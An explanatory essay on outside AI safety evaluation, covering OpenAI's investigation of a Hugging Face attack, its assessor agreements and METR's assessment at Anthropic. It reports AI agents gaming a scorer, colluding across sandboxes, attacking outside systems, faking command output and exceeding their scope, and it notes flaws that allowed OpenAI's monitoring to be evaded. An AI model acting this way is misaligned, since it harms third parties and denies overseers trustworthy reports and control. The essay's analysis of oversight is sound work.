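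OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The model reached Critical in cybersecurity and was the company's first public model to reach High in self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the release of GPT-6 Astra to its own framework and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to its own standard, and no statute appears to have required either decision. But under SB 53, releasing GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards the framework prescribes could have been illegal. The law still left OpenAI to set the threshold and decide whether the model had crossed it.

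Officials were also pressing OpenAI in other ways. In June, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

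### Fixed criteria and second tests

The dispute over how to score Sol would matter less if everyone had agreed on the rules beforehand. For a verdict with legal consequences, the rules would need to specify the model version, the number of runs, the limits on time and computing, the tools, and how to handle cheating and faulty tasks. The developer shouldn't write the rules alone, and nobody should change them after seeing the results.

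The rules can be public while the test questions stay secret, so that developers can't train their models on the questions. New questions can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

A second evaluator can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose a second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first. If a model has to fail both tests to fail overall, 88% of failed models are unsafe, but 36 unsafe models pass instead of 20. If failing either test is enough, only 4 unsafe models pass, but 171 safe ones fail. To choose between these rules, a regulator has to decide which mistake is worse. If Heron recognises both tests, the errors aren't independent and the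 second test may add very little.

A second test of a different kind is less likely to share the first one's errors, but the two results may be hard to reconcile. Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's decoy test, but worse when Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models would attack software outside the scope of their task. With its cyber filters off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

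Both results may be accurate, because the situations differed. In the Institute's test, Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It may also have noticed that the environment was simulated. A regulator asking whether Astra stays within its authorised scope would have had good evidence for either answer. Investigating why the results differ would be more sensible than averaging them, which would hide the reason.

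### Inconclusive verdicts and appeals

An evaluator should be able to call a result inconclusive when the evidence supports neither a pass nor a fail. Suppose a law says Heron may attempt to break out in at most 1% of runs. The evaluator could pass Heron if the upper bound on its rate is below 1%, fail it if the lower bound is above 1%, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. Heron would pass with no attempts in 300 runs and fail with ten. Three attempts in 300 runs, or none in 100, would be inconclusive. METR's standard result for Sol would also be inconclusive under a 20-hour limit, because its interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.

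An inconclusive verdict should have its own consequences, because otherwise developers could benefit from giving evaluators too little time. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra was in effect such a verdict, and the company responded by tightening its controls and pausing work that didn't comply with them. A law could likewise impose temporary restrictions and set a deadline for further tests.

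Developers also need a way to appeal a mistaken failure to someone who wasn't involved in the evaluation. Good grounds would include a broken test, testing the wrong version of the model, or a departure from the agreed rules. If a law had treated breaking into Zero Energy as a failure, for example, OpenAI could fairly have asked the Institute to fix the router and run the test again. Any restrictions should normally stay in place during the appeal, but the decision should have a short deadline so that a safe model isn't held back for months.

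An appeal against a failed evaluation shouldn't let a company retest a model until it passes. If a test misses 20% of unsafe models, an unsafe model would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. Unless the first test was invalid, the new results should be added to the old ones.

Developers won't appeal against a mistaken pass, so a regulator or a second evaluator should be able to reopen the decision when new evidence appears, for example when a better scaffold reveals an ability the first evaluator missed.

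## Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI let outside investigators into its offices before Altman pledged to embed any. On 29 July 2026, eight days after publishing an account of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how its agents had behaved. In that investigation, and in four agreements it signed in November, OpenAI had a large say in what the outsiders could examine but left the conclusions mostly to them.

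### Six days on the premises

METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to join them. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a copy of the opening of their report, states that they spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they told it that there were gaps in the data. Reuters reported that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original plan, they would have had to write their report from data they knew to be incomplete.

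OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning. Even if all three had been there every day with the full set, each would have had to read more than 70 a day. They had other AI agents do much of the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the warning in their report that these reading agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and a post in which Greenblatt called their output often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Most of this analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR took no fee, but OpenAI covered the computing costs, which the investigators put at about $400,000.

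### What the investigators found

In a summary that shares the report's title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) traced the attack to a hacking test that OpenAI had set its agents. On 8 July, an agent set up an unsanctioned message board after deciding that its task had no legitimate solution. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other, although OpenAI had put them in separate sandboxes.

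The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. The most common reason they gave was that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Some of the agents also tampered with the evidence by deliberately faking the output of commands. The investigators found this in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set. They saw only obvious trial runs and no successful change to the records from which OpenAI produced the transcripts, but they could have missed other fakes.

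Greenblatt also reported that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is the most reassuring finding but one of the less secure, because the sweep for signs of deception relied on AI agents that could miss subtler cases. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. The AI agent that wrote up the episode for the investigators did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive, and a second AI agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators had no specific evidence that either had understated it on purpose.

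An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise attributes the attack mainly to an internal model operating under reduced safeguards. The investigators couldn't query this model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. They could read what its agents had written, but they couldn't rerun it with different instructions to see whether it still attacked. Their report therefore has much stronger evidence about what happened than about what caused it.

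### What OpenAI left out of scope

The investigation covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. In a conference presentation, OpenAI traced its agents' use of such message boards back to training in May and said that the agents were still compromising its own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation covered neither of these developments, and the agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's plans to prevent another breach.

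These exclusions leave out most of what a court would want to know. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would help to establish whether OpenAI noticed the message boards in May and what it did about them. The investigators could describe the agents' conduct in July in detail without covering the company's conduct in the two months before. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, says the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, only one of the 80 is known to have had an outside investigation of this kind, and that investigation covered a single week of activity.

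OpenAI also wrote its own report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which states that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR and Redwood hadn't seen the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, but the statement could give readers the impression that they endorsed it.

### Redactions and self-restraint

The investigators state at the start of their report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore see where something important is missing, but they have to trust the investigators' judgement that the other redactions didn't matter.

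OpenAI also commented on the draft. The investigators told Reuters that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, and stood by their findings. Changes in emphasis can still matter, because most people will read only the summary of such a long, technical report.

They also admitted that they worried a harsh or revealing report would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This is the pressure that Chan described, but it extends beyond METR's own prospects. Even an evaluator that never expected to work at OpenAI again might soften a report so that the next company would let other evaluators in. More donations wouldn't remove this motive, but a legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would, because a developer could no longer respond to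 an unwelcome report by keeping the next team out.

Outsiders can't tell how much the worry changed the text, but the admission gives readers a reason to treat the report's criticisms as a minimum.

OpenAI's control over publication varied widely that summer. When METR evaluated Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's whole post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, in a pilot separate from the Hugging Face investigation. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

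The evaluators found several ways to evade the monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, although they expected more openness in future. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI learned about flaws it could fix, but the pilot was less useful to outsiders who wanted to know how well OpenAI monitors its agents, because most of the evidence stayed with the company.

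### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

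Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved may well break a rule on sensitive information, and thezvi described the alleged offence as improper sharing during an outside safety collaboration. To judge whether the stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext, an outsider would need to know what the three had shared, whether anyone had authorised it, and how OpenAI treats similar breaches that don't involve evaluators.

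Whichever account of the dismissals is right, employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with evaluators have reason to be careful about what they say to the next ones. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. He was reporting what others told him, and he has a grievance.

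### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its pilot assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi noticed that it didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

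The four agreements differ widely. METR will study reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and behaviour that scores well is strengthened. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from thezvi's account.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its tests and monitors missed? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations? | What do a model's internals reveal about unwanted behaviour in training, and how can OpenAI fix it? |
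| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | – |
| Team | Six people | – | – | Interpretability researchers, number not given |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, selected staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety case documents, selected staff | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
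| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| Exclusions | Material OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Other training runs; the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed | How results affect release decisions, which OpenAI intends to cover in 2027 | – |

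METR can choose what to look for in the training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This lets it follow up unexpected results, which an evaluator with a fixed list of tests couldn't do. But it can't pursue them in other runs. METR had proposed a much broader survey in October and asked to analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example. It wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is meant to be broader than the summer pilot, though the two sides had yet to agree on its scope.

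Transluce will assess the tests themselves, which is valuable because OpenAI relies on them when it argues that a model is safe. If the tests miss a kind of misbehaviour, a model can score well on them and still misbehave in that way. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because an internal-only model did most of the damage in July.

thezvi thought Goodfire's agreement looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help to debug them, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. This may make the models safer, but it also means that Goodfire would be judging models it had helped to improve. Accountants try to avoid that position by not auditing books they have kept themselves. The Information reported that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for over $5bn, and that Goodfire turned it down.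 The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but a company that has attracted one such offer may reasonably hope for another.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will look for subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. It will assess four claims in two stages:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion.
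3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Each claim makes up for a weakness in another. Training might accidentally reward subversion, for example by giving a model a higher score when it hides a shortcut from the scorer. Apollo can look for such rewards in the training data and records, but may not recognise all of them. Red teaming tests the finished model, regardless of what its training rewarded. But a model that recognises the tests may behave well only during them, so Apollo also wants to know how models behave in OpenAI's daily work.

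The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. A record of internal use with no known subversion would look the same whether no model had attempted subversion or several had without anyone noticing. To tell these apart, Apollo needs evidence that the monitoring would catch subversion, such as tests of whether the monitors find planted examples. The flaws that METR and Redwood found over the summer are a reason not to assume that it would.

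Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. Each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess. If OpenAI's redactions weaken the evidence readers can see, Apollo is allowed to explain how, which METR and Redwood couldn't do for their monitoring pilot.

### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in July. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitoring logs. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

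Such a rule is reasonable because people misremember, and a casual remark can sound like an established fact in a report. A formal statement is also better evidence than gossip because OpenAI is accountable for it. The right to disclose a refusal gives Apollo some leverage, since a report with several refused attestations would embarrass OpenAI.

Requesting an attestation could expose the engineer. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and if only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily work out who talked. This would be a risk at any company, and the October dismissals make it worse at OpenAI.

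OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious concern therefore can't take it to Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved the contact. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements about things they learn informally, but both routes still go through the company.

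A better rule would keep the standard of proof but let Apollo protect its source. An independent person could check disputed statements against internal records and tell Apollo whether it may rely on the statements. This rule would fit naturally in the section of OpenAI's protocols on oversight and dispute resolution.

### Do the pilots meet Altman's pledge?

Altman promised to "do the same" as Amodei, so it is fair to compare the pilots with Amodei's plan for a permanent team that checks the company's conduct as well as its models.

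The pilots address alignment, and the assessors will see unreleased models and training records that outsiders rarely see. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, Apollo's assessment comes closest to AAL-2, one level above the recommended minimum. But AAL-2 calls for interviews across several departments, and OpenAI could prevent this by approving interviewees from only one.

The pilots fall short in other respects. Six weeks or four months isn't ongoing access, even if OpenAI later renews the agreements. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal chat. She asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

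"Employee-like" access must at least include what most employees have, such as internal chat. Chat would also be useful to evaluators, because people often discuss a problem with colleagues long before anyone puts it in a formal document. OpenAI could reply that its own employees don't see everything either. Its researchers couldn't use the model behind the July attack, and a company has good reason to restrict its most valuable secrets. That could justify withholding some things from evaluators, but not access that most employees have.

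The most important omission is whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. thezvi regarded checking this as the primary job of an embedded evaluator and pointed out that none of the four assessments addresses it. The missing access matters most for this question. Apollo can use training data and experiments to study whether a model is deceptive, but it would need messages and frank conversations with staff to discover whether managers skipped a safety step to meet a release date. So OpenAI could still be breaking its commitments even if all four assessors reported good news.

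The three dismissed researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and said the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the METR agreement extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

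Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, went further and objected to OpenAI setting different terms for each assessor. This criticism is weaker, because a team that studies training runs needs different records from a team that reviews tests, and uniform terms could easily mean giving every team the least access. But OpenAI must agree to every difference, so a reader can't tell which restrictions come from the nature of the work and which from the company's preferences.

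### OpenAI's case for agreed scopes

OpenAI argues that outside assessments should start from an agreed scope. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles, one of which gives a company time before publication to fix the problems assessors find. According to Reuters, OpenAI also wanted assessors to control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and wanted companies to be able to protect sensitive information.

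An agreed scope can help the evaluator. OpenAI has to gather the right records and set up secure accounts before the work begins, and the Hugging Face team lost time because the transcripts it first received were incomplete. A small team with no defined question could spend months reading without reaching a conclusion. If the scope is public, the company can't quietly narrow the question once the results look bad, and readers can see what the evaluator didn't examine.

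Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points are reasonable. Starting with four limited projects lets OpenAI learn how to protect its secrets before it gives outsiders more access. It has also been more specific about its assessors' tasks than it would have needed to be if it had only promised them employee-like access.

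But these arguments only support agreeing where an evaluator starts, not requiring the evaluator to stop there. The Hugging Face investigators needed more time and data than OpenAI had planned, and got them only because OpenAI chose to invite them back. An agreement could instead let assessors widen the scope when they find evidence of a serious problem, with an independent person to settle objections about security or cost. OpenAI could still prepare the records for the original question, and assessors could follow a lead from May even though the agreement began in July.

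The second Transluce assessment will be an early test of whether outside evaluators' access deepens over time. OpenAI intends to give Transluce more models, more of its alignment evaluations, and information on how the results affect decisions to release a model. That information would help an outside assessor examine what OpenAI does when a test goes badly, which the current pilots don't cover.

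## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced the terms for its first embedded METR team on 15 October 2026, a month before OpenAI signed its four agreements. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The investigation had started in August under different terms that let Anthropic cut anything that wasn't already public, so it doesn't show how well the October terms work.

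### The October terms

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

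Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fixed the redaction categories in advance. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This is much more open than OpenAI's arrangement, where assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone it hasn't approved.

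Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits to METR. CNA gives the same three as examples of what Anthropic may redact. All three exclusions have good reasons, but any of them could hide something the team needs. Customer data shows what Claude does outside tests. Privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers, who often lead the inquiry into a serious incident, so METR might be unable to read the frankest account of what went wrong. Architecture could matter if a new design let a model reason more internally and less in text that a monitor can read.

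Anthropic withholds architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six-person METR team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's conclusions.

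Anthropic says an embedded evaluator needs specialist expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets this definition more easily than Accenture's Faculty, whose work Anthropic pays for.

### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Those in the third have similar publication rights and employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

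SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

A review of biological weapons risks may well contain details that nobody should publish, but a power to redact them would be enough. A veto also lets Anthropic suppress a finding that its safeguards are weak. Because Anthropic will decide on SecureBio's promotion after seeing the review, SecureBio has something to lose by being harsh, even if nobody at either organisation thinks of it that way.

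Anthropic also had a veto over some of METR's own work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. All three reviewers work at METR, and they took on the review before the October announcement, without the access that the announcement describes. They based their review solely on the internal version of the report and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. This is mildly reassuring, though the public might never hear of a review that Anthropic did block.

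### Eleven weeks of data and interviews

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one (a process called recursive self-improvement), dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

The question grew out of METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR objected that the company had used a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. For the new assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR received internal data to examine that possibility.

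According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who quotes METR's account at length, the data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models) and on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time;
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- the amount of code staff produced, and spending on AI agents;
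- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on a wide range of topics, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believes the two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. Their help probably saved weeks, but it also meant that METR received much of the evidence through the people whose measurements it was assessing.

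METR took no payment for the assessment. It gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut material from it to produce the public version.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's main public measure is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR found that the scores of successive Anthropic models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

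Part of the evidence comes from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could place them on the same timeline as the released models because it knew when most Anthropic employees got access to them. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes these unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

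The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty. Going from 90% to 95% on a test could be a small advance or a large one, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

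Other changes to the method mattered less. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version still gave a figure of around two.

The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the same scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he put the acceleration at about 1.4.

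Both interpretations can fit the same data. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year (these numbers are invented). Progress may have sped up to 1.9 times the old rate, or one large training run may have added 5 points while ordinary progress added 14, which is 1.4 times the old rate. Under the second explanation, the index would rise by only 14 points in the next year unless there was another such jump.

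METR thought the newest unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. If so, outsiders can't refute the conclusion by disputing the scores, and the strongest evidence for it is hidden from them.

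There are two further reasons for caution. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own past ones. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said the check convinced him.

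METR's overall conclusion relies on its staff's judgement as well as on the index. Most staff on the project believed that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported some disagreement within the team. thezvi wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for.

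The conclusion applies to tasks with a clear specification and a result that someone can grade. METR is less certain how much progress has accelerated on broader, less well-defined work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share.

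The interview evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish is suggestive but mixed. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so the team never ran some experiments, and that it now tests many more ideas with AI's help. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

Staff gave much larger estimates of their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. By comparison, a METR survey of 349 technical workers, described in *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported improvement of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that.

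Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, Anthropic's models would not necessarily improve 12 times faster. Someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for computing power, and the experiment may fail.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

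### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The dispute over whether Anthropic has reached the threshold is therefore also about whether those protections are due.

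In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

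Anthropic's best estimate was indeed below two, but its public wording treated the question as settled when the private report had left it open. Someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined a speed-up of only 1.3. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

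METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the longer assessment. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

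METR could make this criticism because it had read the private report. The correction reached the public about three months after the original statement. The case supports Amodei's argument for embedded evaluators, that companies choose what to leave out of their own reports.

The verdict also depends on which speed-up counts towards the threshold. If the total pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That would meet a twofold threshold for total progress, but not one that counts only AI's contribution. With the same 80% share, METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 imply a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.2 to 2.6. That range is too wide to show which day Anthropic crossed the threshold, so it would be wiser to put the protections in place well before the central estimate reaches two.

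Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company already appeared to have crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said the same in a filing for its stock market listing, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company says it is evaluating the implications but has not said what it will do in response.

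### Redactions and what readers can check

Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Under the terms of the assessment, METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

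Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and publishing them could show others how to go faster. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the tradeoff.

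The roadmap argument is serious, because a detailed list of what makes AI research faster would help every competitor, and anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly has reason to keep it private. But the argument also suits a company that wants to protect its trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions safety alone would justify.

Readers can check some of METR's findings much better than others:

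| METR's finding | What readers can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress has roughly doubled | Scores of released models and other public data | Scores and dates of the unreleased models |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Some interviews and poll results | Most of the evidence METR found convincing |
| No major bottleneck is in sight for 12 months | METR's conclusion and its stated doubts | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |
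| The August report understated the acceleration | The public wording and short quotations from the private version | The rest of the private report |

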